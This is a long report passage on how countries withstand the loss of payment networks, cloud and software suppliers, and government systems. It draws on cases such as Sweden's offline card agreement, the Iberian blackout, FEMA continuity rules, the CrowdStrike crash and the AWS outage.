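Local supply works best for services that are simple and bulky. Even these usually need something from elsewhere:

| Service | What a well-prepared area could supply | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Local wells or lakes, with pumps | Electricity or fuel, treatment chemicals |
| Heat | Wood or peat | Boiler parts, electricity for pumps |
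| Electricity | Enough for priority users | Batteries, control equipment, often fuel |
| Basic food | Grain, potatoes, milk | Fertiliser, diesel, machine parts |
| Common medicines | Several weeks of stock | Active ingredients |
| Advanced medicines | Existing stock only | Almost everything needed to make more |
| Computing | Existing machines, if they have power | New chips, spare parts, software updates |

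A national pharmaceutical industry offers less protection than it seems to if its ingredients come from abroad. In February 2026, Finland's government added materials needed for domestic medicine production to the reserves that companies can hold with state support, according to the economics ministry's announcement *Huoltovarmuus* (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2026). These reserves can keep production going if imports stop, but only until the materials run out.

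Unlike medicines, computers are not consumed when they are used. A hospital with its own servers and electricity could keep its computer systems running for years, including some AI models. But it could not make replacements, because the most advanced chips come from a few factories that rely on specialised machines from several countries. The servers also wouldn't be much use if their software stopped working whenever it could not contact the company that sold it.

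## How can people pay when the payment network is down?

Even a shop with stock and electricity can't sell anything if its customers can't pay, which is why Coop closed its shops in July 2021. Swedes are especially exposed because they hardly use cash. In a September 2025 survey, about 92 percent had used a card, or a card stored on a phone, for their last purchase in a shop, and 5 percent had paid cash, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The law makes the Riksbank responsible for ensuring that people can pay in crises and in war. It has mainly tried to do this by extending offline payment, in which a shop accepts a payment without contacting the customer's bank at the time, and by keeping cash usable.

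### How a card can pay without a connection

A card payment involves the customer, the shop, the bank that issued the card, and the acquirer, which handles card payments for the shop. A card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, links the acquirer to the bank and sets the rules. An ordinary payment goes like this:

1. The customer inserts or taps the card, and the terminal reads it. This needs only electricity.
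2. The terminal sends a request to the acquirer, which needs the shop's data connection.
3. The acquirer passes the request through the card network to the customer's bank, which needs connections between all three.
4. The bank checks the customer's identity, the balance and the risk of fraud. Its own computers must be working.
5. The bank's answer returns to the terminal over the same connections.
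6. The money moves between the companies later, often the next day. This step can wait.

An offline payment skips steps 2 to 5. The customer must insert the physical card and enter the PIN. The terminal checks that the card is genuine and the PIN is correct (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025, *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*). The card's chip can then approve the purchase itself, up to a limit the bank has set. The terminal saves the payment and sends it to the acquirer once the connection returns (Riksbank, *Offline payments*). The acquirer then pays the shop, and the bank takes the money from the customer's account.

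The floor limit caps each offline purchase, and a separate limit on the chip caps the total that the customer can spend offline. If the chip allows 3,000 kronor in total and the customer has already spent 2,100 offline, it will decline a purchase of 1,000 kronor, even if the floor limit is 2,000. The running total resets the next time the bank approves a purchase online.

The card's chip doesn't hold the account balance. If the account is empty, the bank covers any purchase within the floor limit and has to recover the money from its customer. The shop only has to wait for its money, though it could lose it if the terminal breaks before sending the stored payments.

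### What Sweden's agreement covers

Since 1 July 2026, people in Sweden have been able to pay by card offline for food, medicines and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days. Seven banks, Visa, Mastercard, four acquirers and the main grocery and pharmacy chains have joined the agreement that allows this, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The agreement covers most Visa and Mastercard cards these banks have issued to adults.

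*Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (Riksbank, 2025) sets out terms that the parties promise only to "strive" for. The floor limit should be at least 2,000 kronor, and the total offline spending allowed on a new card should cover at least a household's essential purchases for a week. Shops should be able to store seven days of payments, and their terminals should always try to reach the bank before going offline. The Riksbank agrees the exact total with each bank separately, so customers may not know how much they can spend offline.

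The agreement does not cover contactless payments and cards on phones, which 18 percent of people had used for their last purchase in a shop. It also leaves out unmanned petrol stations and everyone under 18. It excludes adults whose bank will not let them overdraw an account, because an offline payment could overdraw it. These adults often have little money and are also less likely to have cash put aside. Older cards may have a lower limit until the bank updates the chip or replaces the card.

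Offline approval also wouldn't help if the shop's own tills failed, as Coop's did. Some large Spanish shops have stand-alone terminals that can charge customers and issue invoices, which would help more in that kind of attack.

Iceland introduced a similar arrangement on the same day. It allows up to 50,000 krónur (about €350) per card for necessities, again with a physical card and PIN, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026). Banks may set a higher limit or allow other goods. Customers with older cards must first activate them by making one ordinary purchase with the PIN, so someone who always pays by phone could find during an outage that their card doesn't work. The central bank also advises people to memorise their PINs, since they can't look them up in a banking app when the internet is down.

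In March 2025, Denmark and Norway already had offline card payments or were about to introduce them, according to a Riksbank announcement in nocash.ro's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* (2025). Both countries have national card networks, so they can change the rules for those cards through their own laws or agreements. Finland has legislated for backup accounts that would let customers reach their money if their bank's own systems, rather than the payment network, collapsed.

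### Cash needs a network too

A banknote works without electricity, but it has to reach the customer first. In Sweden, banknotes go from the Riksbank to a depot and then by van to cash machines, where customers withdraw them to spend in shops. The shops then need somewhere to deposit the notes and somewhere to get change.

This chain broke down in 2025 without any attack. Bankomat, the company that runs the big banks' cash machines, took over cash deliveries from the security firm Loomis and struggled. The Riksbank reports that between May and September, up to 30 percent of Bankomat's machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few working machines.

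The banks still met their legal duty to give 99.7 percent of the population a withdrawal point within 25 km, largely by counting Ica supermarkets. Only customers of two banks can withdraw cash there, and only if there is enough in the till. Distance to a withdrawal point is a poor measure of how many people the system can serve in an emergency. The telecoms regulator calculated that the banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply.

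#### Who pays to keep cash usable?

A third of small businesses in the Riksbank's 2025 survey did not accept cash. Those that had stopped mainly blamed the risk of robbery and other security problems, followed by the time cash takes to handle and the difficulty of depositing it. Many deposit machines accept only 500 to 1,000 kronor a day and no coins.

The costs of handling cash also take up a larger share of cash takings as fewer people use it. Suppose a grocer sells goods worth 200,000 kronor a week and pays 1,000 kronor for cash collection and change. If customers pay 40 percent in cash, this costs 1.25 percent of the cash takings. At 5 percent, it costs 10 percent. The share of Swedes who had paid cash for their last purchase in a shop fell from 40 percent in about 2010 to 5 percent in 2025. Banks face the same problem with their cash machines, which they must fill and guard however few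 people use them. A company that looks only at its own accounts has good reason to stop handling cash, even if everyone would miss it in a crisis.

Swedish law used to let most shops refuse cash, even though it is legal tender. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies have had to accept it at staffed tills, with some exceptions, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. Banks must also let private customers deposit cash, and shops must have access to services for getting change and depositing daily takings. The law doesn't cover petrol stations. The Riksbank wanted it to include staffed ones, and argued that this would cost little because all the major chains already accept cash there.

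#### A thousand kronor at home

In March 2026 the Riksbank advised every household to keep about 1,000 kronor (around €93) in cash per adult. That should pay for a week's essential goods, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Just over 40 percent of households already had that much, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). The Riksbank also recommends keeping both small and large notes, having cards from different networks, and having access to Swish, the phone payment service owned by Swedish banks.

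Keeping 1,000 kronor in cash at home costs 20 kronor a year in lost interest at a rate of 2 percent, which makes it one of the cheapest reserves against a service cutoff. Setting that money aside is harder for people who have nothing left at the end of the month.

### What happened in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It returned to some places that afternoon, but to others only the next morning. In many areas, data connections took another two hours to return.

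Cremades and colleagues, who work at Spain's central bank, compared payments with those on a normal Monday three weeks earlier. For the two days after the blackout, they used ordinary days from the previous week:

| | 28 April | 29 April | 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | −55% | +9% | +33% |
| Cash withdrawals | −34% | +114% | +105% |
| Bizum phone payments | −75% | +78% | +132% |

CaixaBank's customers on the mainland spent 42 percent less by card in shops on the day of the blackout, according to CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*. The central bank's card figures by sector start at noon, after a normal morning, which probably explains part of the difference between the two sources. CaixaBank's customers cut spending on essential goods by 34 percent, less than on anything else.

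The central payment systems kept working throughout the power cut. The main problem was that many shops had no power for tills, scales and lights. Card terminals were less of a problem because their batteries usually last about 24 hours in normal use. At the worst moments, card payments at small shops fell by more than 80 percent. Large shops did much better, with almost no drop in the early afternoon, because more of them had generators and could approve cards offline. Some also served customers whose usual shops had closed.

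These figures can't show how many shops were able to sell, because a shop that took only cash looks the same in the data as one that had closed. So nobody knows how far cash replaced the missing card payments. Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025), in *Keep calm and carry cash*, argue that cash became the only means of payment for many people. That is plausible, but they work for the European Central Bank, which issues euro banknotes, and their evidence is mostly about withdrawals.

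People who had no cash when the power failed often couldn't get any. Fewer than 4 percent of Spanish cash machines had an alternative power source, and all of them need a data connection. González Constán (2026) reports in *How do we pay when the power goes out?* that some machines ran out of notes while others shut down with money still inside. Generators for every machine would be expensive and might attract thieves, so Cremades and colleagues suggest emergency machines in a few critical places.

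Sweden would probably find it harder than Spain to fall back on cash. In Spain, 57 percent of consumers mainly pay with cash in ordinary shops, and all establishments accept it, according to the Banco de España's *Cash remains the primary means of payment at brick-and-mortar stores* (2026). Spaniards therefore already carry notes, and shops already keep change. But in a blackout, Sweden's wider use of offline card payments should now help shops that have backup power.

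### A deliberate cutoff that lasts longer than a week

Sweden's offline card scheme is designed to work for seven days. That is longer than Spain's blackout, which lasted less than a day, but Swedish civil defence has to plan for a war in Europe that disrupts important services for at least three months.

Some households could stretch their offline limits by spending less. Banks couldn't easily raise the limits during an outage, because they are stored on the card's chip and changing them requires a connection or a new card. It would be better to set a higher total limit in advance. Banks might object because they would bear the losses, but the state could agree to cover them. If 8 million adults each spent 1,000 kronor a week offline and the banks never recovered 3 percent of it, the guarantee would cost the state 240 million kronor a week, less than half of what Sweden budgeted for its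 northern grain reserves.

Brief connections would help a great deal. The total resets after one online approval, so a shop that could connect for an hour a day could reset the totals on its customers' cards and send its stored payments. An opponent would therefore have to keep the connections down almost continuously, or attack the terminals. Shops would also need the stored payments to go through before they could use the money to pay wages and suppliers.

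In a long outage, cash builds up in shops. If a town's 10,000 adults each have 1,000 kronor at home, most of that 10 million will be in the shops' safes after a week of shopping. For people to spend it again, employers would have to pay wages in cash, or banks would have to hand it out. Without working computers, a bank would need another record of who still had money in their account.

A threat alone could also empty cash machines. Faella and Zamora-Pérez estimate that in the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, demand for new euro banknotes in five nearby countries, including Finland, was about 36 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. On the busiest day, demand reached €80 million, almost three times the expected daily average. Cash that households already have at home prevents some of this rush.

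### A cutoff ordered from abroad

Sweden has no national card network, so nearly all its card payments depend on two American companies, Visa and Mastercard. If either withdrew, or the US government ordered both to, the offline agreement would be of little use. A chip might still approve a purchase, but the floor limit that guarantees payment is part of the network's own rules, and the acquirer would lose its usual route to the customer's bank. Having both a Visa and a Mastercard helps only if one of the networks is still working.

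The networks would lose very little compared with the target. Most small Swedish businesses that could estimate the cost of receiving payments put it at 2 percent of turnover or less, and the card network gets only part of that. A shop that can't take payment loses the whole sale. A government that orders the cutoff doesn't lose the network's fees itself. In the bargaining model, a coercer with such small losses can wait almost as long as the target needs to replace the service.

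But cards' 92 percent share overstates Sweden's vulnerability, in Keohane and Nye's sense. In the Riksbank's survey, 91 percent of people had used Swish in the past month and 74 percent of small businesses accepted it, although only 2 percent of people had used it for their last purchase in a shop. Swish moves money directly between bank accounts through the Riksbank's system, so it could keep working without Visa or Mastercard. Since most people already use the app, many shops would mainly need to handle far more payments through it. Some other phone services offer less protection than they appear to. Vipps MobilePay, for example, is Nordic, but its payments in Sweden go through the card networks.

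Swish needs an internet connection and a phone, which in practice runs software from Apple or Google. An opponent that stopped both card payments and data connections would leave Swedes with only cash. The Riksbank and Swish's owners have been studying an offline version this year. The Riksbank calls it a priority that would strengthen "national sovereignty" in payments.

Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in 2014 because of American sanctions, so Russia built a state-owned system to process domestic card payments. When both networks suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, cards issued by Russian banks kept working inside the country, though not abroad. Russia had taken roughly a year to move domestic payments to the new system. A country that started building one only after a cutoff would have to rely on cash, bank transfers and any phone payments that still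 worked until the system was ready.

The number of national card networks in the EU has fallen as Visa and Mastercard have grown. Europe's main planned alternative is the digital euro, which is designed to allow offline payments. The European Central Bank hopes to issue it in 2029 if the EU passes the necessary law. Sweden doesn't use the euro, and its central bank, the Riksbank, wants an inquiry into the laws needed for a digital krona to begin only once the European Central Bank has decided to issue the digital euro.

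## Can a government keep working without its usual systems and suppliers?

A pensions agency that loses its computers still has a director, a budget and a duty to pay, so it needs continuity of operations, which means keeping its essential functions going. Continuity of government is the set of arrangements that preserve lawful authority and decision-making in a catastrophe. A country needs it if it loses its president and cabinet, because there may be nobody with the authority to give orders even if every computer is running.

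A coercer can exploit a government that cannot pay its pensioners or is unsure who is in charge. Unpaid pensioners will press the government to give in, and confusion over who is in charge may leave it unable to refuse a demand or even order the release of its reserves.

### What a continuity plan contains

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets the continuity rules for US federal agencies and publishes most of them. Its *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) applies to executive departments, the intelligence agencies and the Postal Service, among others. Suppose one of these agencies pays pensions from an office in Washington.

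A government agency starts by choosing its essential functions, the work that can't wait, such as paying pensions. It then maps the staff, equipment, data and sites that each function depends on, and looks for single points of failure. Agencies have chosen badly in the past. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 34 federal continuity plans in 2004, one plan listed only 3 essential functions and another listed 399, too many to set clear priorities. Many programmes that mattered greatly to the public were missing.

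Next, the agency lists who takes over if its director is dead or unreachable. FEMA requires at least three successors for each leadership post, identified by job title so that the list stays valid when someone resigns. Departments with major emergency responsibilities must include a successor who works far from the director.

The US presidency shows why a leader's successors should not all be in one place. On 25 April 2026 a gunman attacked a Washington dinner attended by President Trump, the vice president, the speaker of the House and many cabinet members. Senator Chuck Grassley, who is 92 and third in line, was not there, according to Reuters' *Who takes charge if the US president is incapacitated?* (2026). Presidents usually keep one successor away from events such as the State of the Union speech, though no law requires it. They do not normally do so for this dinner, so Grassley's absence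 may have been luck.

A successor also needs the legal power to act, so the agency writes down who may sign contracts or commit money in an emergency, when that authority begins and ends, and what its limits are. Some delegations go to a named person because the task requires a particular qualification.

The staff then need somewhere to work. A hot site operates around the clock and can take over immediately, while a warm site has most of the equipment and must be running within 12 hours. A cold site has basic equipment, but someone has to go there to switch it on. FEMA wants alternate sites to have separate power and telephone connections from headquarters where possible. Staff may also work from home, but FEMA warns agencies not to rely on this alone, because a power cut or network failure would stop people from working.

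Essential records include pension entitlements, bank details and the continuity plan itself. Each alternate site holds a packet with contact numbers, an inventory of the records and instructions for accessing them. The agency also ranks four communication methods in advance, for example the office telephone, then mobile phones, satellite phones and radio, so that two people who lose contact will try the same method next.

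If the Washington staff can't move or nobody can reach them, the agency hands its work and its legal authority to a trained group in another region. FEMA calls this devolution. The handover can happen without an order if the plan sets conditions for it, such as a set number of hours without contact from headquarters. Since nobody has to travel, pension payments could continue with almost no gap.

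Returning to normal is the job of a separate team, which assesses the damage, finds or repairs an office, replaces the supplies that staff have used up, and moves the work back in order of priority. FEMA's main deadlines are:

| Task | Deadline or frequency |
|---|---|
| Perform essential functions at an alternate site | Within 12 hours of activating the plan |
| Keep performing them | At least 30 days, or until normal work resumes |
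| Account for emergency staff | Within 12 hours |
| Account for all employees in the affected area | Within five days |
| Test lists of emergency contacts | Monthly |
| Test main and backup communications | Quarterly |
| Test recovery of essential records and computer systems | Yearly |
| Practise essential functions | Yearly for those that support national functions, every two years for the rest |

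Agencies must also plan for disruptions that last more than 30 days, but FEMA does not specify how much longer they must be able to survive.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

FEMA based its 2024 rules on a presidential directive from 2016. On 19 January 2025, the day before he left office, President Biden issued a new memorandum on national continuity policy, which does not appear to be public. Two months later, President Trump's order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025) required a review of all continuity policies, including Biden's memorandum, within 180 days. It also called the government's overlapping lists of essential functions bureaucratic and complicated, and gave the Department of Homeland Security a year to propose changes.

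The order also required a national resilience strategy within 90 days, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out about a year late. It says the president must always be able to carry out his duties, and calls for spreading command and communications across the country, which fits FEMA's preference for dispersed offices. But it announces no new continuity directive, so as far as outsiders can tell, the old detailed rules still apply to agencies.

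FEMA tells agencies to test their plans against all hazards, but the White House considers that approach outdated and wants planning to follow realistic assessments of risk instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The White House's approach could stop agencies from wasting money on remote dangers, but it could also lead them to neglect a kind of cutoff that has never happened before. Few people in 2019, for example, would have thought it realistic that a close ally's companies might withdraw their services.

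FEMA's future is also uncertain. The National Homeland Security Consortium's *Discussion Summary* (2026) reports that state and local officials who met in Orlando in June were worried about federal funding cuts and FEMA reform. States can take over shelters and supplies, but they can't check whether a federal department's backup office works.

### The record in emergencies and exercises

New York City had put its emergency command centre in 7 World Trade Center, across the street from the twin towers. Staff evacuated it on the morning of 11 September 2001 and the building collapsed that afternoon, so the city had to set up a new centre on a Hudson River pier during the emergency. The federal government activated its continuity plans, but President Bush struggled to talk to Washington from his plane. He told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, that he could not reach key officials for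 a time and that his line to the vice president kept cutting out.

Hurricane Katrina forced the National Finance Center, which handled payroll for about half a million federal employees, to evacuate New Orleans in 2005. It moved its data to a backup site in Philadelphia and paid people on time. The city's mayor spent nearly 48 hours in a hotel without reliable communications, according to the White House's inquiry. His staff had to improvise with whatever still worked in the flooded city, whereas the payroll center had a distant site and knew exactly what it needed to do there.

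The pandemic kept people out of undamaged buildings, and an alternate office is little help if staff can't safely gather there either. Agencies whose work was digital mostly continued from home. But the Internal Revenue Service had closed the centres where staff open and process paper tax returns, and by mid-May 2020 about 4.7 million paper returns were backlogged. Small supplies also mattered. In March 2021 a Treasury inspector general reported that more than 40 percent of the printers and copiers in the processing operation were out of use, many because they had run out of ink or had a full waste cartridge.

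Federal exercises test whether people arrive and equipment works. William Arkin's *Back to the Bunker* (The Washington Post, 2006) reported that about 4,000 officials from more than 50 agencies were due to leave for emergency sites in June 2006. Outsiders have less evidence about how well such exercises go, because few detailed results reach the public. The GAO recommended in 2004 that FEMA independently verify what agencies told it about their plans. FEMA now assesses each organisation every two years, though agencies still report their own readiness each month.

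An exercise that is announced in advance, and in which every supplier cooperates, is also poor practice for coercion. No opponent cuts the backup line when staff reach the alternate site. The real emergencies were harsher, but no supplier refused to help in any of them.

### When the state's data is in one place

A government's inventory of its essential systems is itself an essential record. South Korea kept its inventory in a data centre in Daejeon, where it also ran many of its online services. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire there while workers were moving backup batteries. Officials first said that the fire had stopped 647 systems. Two weeks later they raised the figure to 709, partly because the system that listed all the others had also gone down.

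By 9 October, after 13 days, the government had restored 193 systems, or 27 percent. Almost all the rest were back by late November. In 2022, after a fire at a private data centre stopped the country's main messaging app, officials said that government systems could recover within three hours.

Some of the loss was permanent. The fire destroyed a shared government drive holding 858 terabytes of data, including the work files of about 125,000 civil servants. The authorities had made no external backup because the drive was so large. Some ministries had told staff to keep their files there instead of on their own computers, which reduced the risk of leaks but left only one copy. Staff recovered some documents from other systems and individual computers.

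Estonia, which has a hostile neighbour and does most of its official business online, keeps copies of ten priority registers abroad, including those of the population, land ownership, businesses and pensions. Under a 2017 agreement, it rents space for them in a Luxembourg data centre that has legal protection similar to an embassy's, so the Luxembourg authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. The arrangement reportedly cost about €2.2 million for the first five years, or about 34 cents per Estonian per year, slightly more than each Swiss resident pays for medicine stocks.

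Estonia keeps copies of government records in Luxembourg, but no emergency has yet forced it to govern from them. The copies would preserve proof of who owns a house or is owed a pension. Using them to run daily services would be harder, because citizens would still need working identity cards and an internet connection.

Ukraine copied government data abroad in a hurry. Its law had required most of that data to stay in the country until parliament changed it a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. On the day of the invasion, an Amazon official and the Ukrainian ambassador in London listed the most important data by hand. Within days, Amazon had sent suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and couriers took them into Ukraine to copy the data. Amazon says it had received about 10 petabytes from ministries, universities and companies by that summer. Microsoft also helped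 move government systems to data centres elsewhere in Europe. According to Microsoft, an early Russian missile strike hit a Ukrainian government data centre.

This is better evidence about coercion than the Korean fire, because Russia was trying to stop the Ukrainian state from functioning, and it kept trying. In December 2024, hackers disabled many of the justice ministry's registers, which people need to sell property or register a birth, and the ministry took weeks to restore them all. A pro-Russian group claimed that it had also deleted backups in Poland. Even if that claim was false, a backup that an attacker can reach through the main system is a weak defence, however far away it is, so at least one copy should be offline.

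Ukraine's evacuation also depended on American companies that wanted to help and provided much of the service for free. Three years later, the United States reportedly threatened to cut off Starlink, which suggests that such help may not last. Moving data to a friendly company abroad reduces the danger from missiles but increases dependence on that company and its government.

### How the International Criminal Court changed supplier

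The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, learned about the risk of depending on an outside supplier in 2025. That February, the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the Court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

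Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the Court and said it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". That wording does not make clear whether Microsoft or the Court closed the account. Khan lost his email but his colleagues kept theirs, so reports that Microsoft had cut off the whole Court were wrong.

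The Court decided to change its software before it knew whether the next sanctions would go further. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software on about 1,800 workstations with openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the Court's registrar, told the paper that the Court had to reduce its dependence and strengthen its technological autonomy. Microsoft responded that it valued the Court as a customer and saw nothing to prevent it from continuing to serve the Court.

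These accounts are compatible. Microsoft may have intended to keep serving the Court, but an order from Washington could have overruled it, and the Court had to plan for that. The Court switched while Microsoft was still supplying it, so it could copy its files and train its staff, unlike Nayara, which had already lost access to its old messages.

Even with new office software, the International Criminal Court still depends on American companies for other services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. His difficulties with card payments resembled those Sweden would face if Visa and Mastercard withdrew.

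### What if the supplier is the problem?

FEMA lists hostile acts by other states among the reasons to activate a continuity plan, and warns that an incident at an outside company can stop an agency's systems. But most of its remedies depend on suppliers being willing to help. It advises agencies to write continuity terms into their contracts and prepare to buy emergency equipment quickly. Priority telephone cards also depend on commercial networks. A contract gives a supplier good reason to find another way to deliver if a flood closes its office, but may be worthless if the supplier's own government orders it to stop.

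An alternate site can fail at the same time as headquarters. FEMA requires alternate sites to provide the systems that staff use every day, which makes sense in a fire because nobody has to learn new software under stress. But if a supplier can disable that software remotely, it can stop work at both sites at once. Distance does not protect against this kind of common-cause failure, which can also occur when a large cloud provider breaks down.

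Thirty days is also short compared with the time needed to change supplier. In the earlier bargaining example, a 30-day plan reduces leverage only from €18 billion to €15 billion. The plan is worth more if staff can use the 30 days to set up a lower-quality service that they can keep running, such as paying every pensioner the same amount as last month and correcting the errors later. To do that, an agency needs only a recent payment list and a working bank connection.

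American agencies have less reason than those of other governments to worry about foreign sanctions on their software, since most large suppliers are American. They can still lose a supplier through a domestic dispute, as they did in 2026 when the government removed an AI supplier from federal work. Other governments could test their exposure during exercises they already hold by blocking a major supplier's services at both the main and alternate sites for a day and seeing which essential functions continue. Finland's simulation of an American "kill switch" suggests that some governments have begun to examine their exposure.

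### Emergency powers out of public view

Continuity plans specify who will hold power when normal checks are weakest, and the public can read only some of these plans. In March 2002 The Washington Post revealed that the Bush administration had been rotating roughly 100 officials through secret sites outside the capital since the September 11 attacks. Congressional leaders said nobody had told them. In 2007 the White House refused to show the classified parts of its continuity plans to Peter DeFazio, a congressman on the House homeland security committee.

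Little has changed since. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) refers to a "Restricted Principals Committee" that the unpublished January memorandum describes. Citizens can learn from the order that the committee exists, but they can't read the memorandum to find out who sits on it or what it may decide.

Governments have good reason to hide the locations of their shelters and the routes officials would take, because an opponent who knew them could attack the backup first. That reason does not apply to the limits of emergency authority, such as how long it lasts and who can end it. A government could publish those limits and let a few legislators inspect the secret details.

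The U.S. Congress is also harder to replace than the executive. A cabinet secretary can become acting president within minutes, but only an election can fill a seat in the House of Representatives. A 2005 law generally gives states 49 days to hold special elections if more than 100 seats are vacant. A House rule from the same year lets the surviving members conduct business in the meantime, even if very few remain.

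Concentrating authority in a few officials could help a government resist coercion, because they can decide quickly and a coercer has fewer people to frighten. But the coercer would also need to persuade only those officials, who could accept a demand in secret or hold out for months while others went without medicine. Voters might not learn the terms until the emergency was over.

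## Does having several suppliers remove the dependence?

A second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first one stops. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated. The share of the time when both are down is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

That is about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for a single supplier. Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's failures come from an event that always stops both. This is common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent supplies together. It takes out both suppliers 0.1 percent of the time, and each also fails separately 0.9 percent of the time:

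0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, or about 0.11 percent

The customer now has no supplier for nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as long as before. Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would shorten that by only about 40 minutes, while halving the share of failures with a common cause would shorten it by more than four hours.

Engineers call this the beta factor model, and it has become the standard method for safety systems, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. Designers of nuclear power plants plan carefully for common causes of failure, but the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded from operating experience that these causes still contribute significantly to the unavailability of the plants' safety systems.

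The one-in-ten share applies to events that happen by chance, but a coercer may be able to choose an event that stops both suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, all answer to the same government. If that government orders the cutoff, having a second supplier from this group doesn't help. In the earlier bargaining example, the coercer's leverage would still be €18 billion however many such suppliers the country had.

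### Where suppliers overlap

Customers often can't see which dependencies their suppliers share. In October 2026, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted both Revolut and Lloyds, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Someone who kept accounts at both banks in case one failed could have had trouble with both at once.

Identity services, which check who may sign in, are another weak point. A company may run its software on two clouds, but if staff sign in to both through one service, its failure locks them out of both. Management systems can have the same problem. HashiCorp sells a service for storing passwords and encryption keys on either Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The system that managed both versions ran in a single Amazon region, and it malfunctioned when that region failed in October 2025, according to HashiCorp's *How resilient is HCP Vault during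 real AWS regional outages?*

Rival cloud companies also buy many of the same chips. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected most modern processors, and the big cloud companies all had to fix their machines at the same time. A chip shortage or an export ban could likewise stop several of them from expanding.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

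On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a new file of detection rules. One rule required Falcon to check a 21st piece of information, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never had to read it. The company also had not tried the file on a small group of customers first.

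About 8.5 million computers crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026* gives an estimated loss of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing on restart, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of installations of the affected type were back online.

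CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that the faulty Falcon update of July 2024 did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, because they did not use the updated file. Windows machines that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes when the file was being distributed were also unaffected. A hospital that bought computers from two manufacturers would have had no extra protection if they all ran Windows and Falcon. A few machines with a different operating system could have kept its most urgent work going.

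CrowdStrike now lets customers decide when and where to install new rules. A customer can therefore update half its computers a day later than the rest, so that one bad file can't stop them all. During that day, the half that waits is less protected against new attacks.

An attacker who controlled the same update system could have crashed the machines on purpose, as the Kaseya attack on Coop's supplier suggests.

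### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. Each region has several zones with separate power and networks, so a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others.

The AWS failure of 19–20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia, the company's oldest and busiest region. Many of Amazon's own services there depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other computers find through an internet address record. Three copies of an updating program, one in each zone, maintained that record. One copy fell far behind and overwrote the new addresses with old ones just as another was deleting old sets of addresses, which left the record empty. The programs could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Amazon ran several copies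 for reliability, but this error could not have happened with only one.

DynamoDB recovered in about three hours. By then the system that starts new virtual servers had built up more work than it could clear, and the region had problems for nearly 15 hours in total. The tracking site Downdetector received over 17 million problem reports. Some customers could not sign in to Amazon's management website, even to manage services in other regions. Some users around the world lost access to Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, because a defect made it check their identities in Virginia.

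Spreading an application across all three zones in Virginia did not help, because the fault affected the whole region. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and applications that could run from another region continued. Ably, which carries live data for other companies' apps, reported no disruption and at most 12 milliseconds of extra delay (Byers, *AWS us-east-1 outage*, 2025). The login company Authress also met its reliability commitments. It had prepared several regions and relied as little as possible on the Amazon systems customers use to make changes (InfoQ, *How Authress Designed for Resilience and Survived a Major AWS Outage*, 2025). Both companies sell reliability, so these accounts are partly advertising.

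These successes are less reassuring to someone worried about coercion, because the companies only moved from one part of Amazon to another. If Amazon itself cut them off, they could lose every region at once. Spreading an application over several cloud companies would avoid that, but few firms want the expense and complexity, according to Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025). No major cloud company had ever failed completely, and 29 of the 116 cloud regions the institute examined for 2024 had no problems all year. Given those odds, it is sensible not to pay for a second cloud to guard against accidents, but a coercer can deliberately cause the total loss of a provider, which no accident has yet done.

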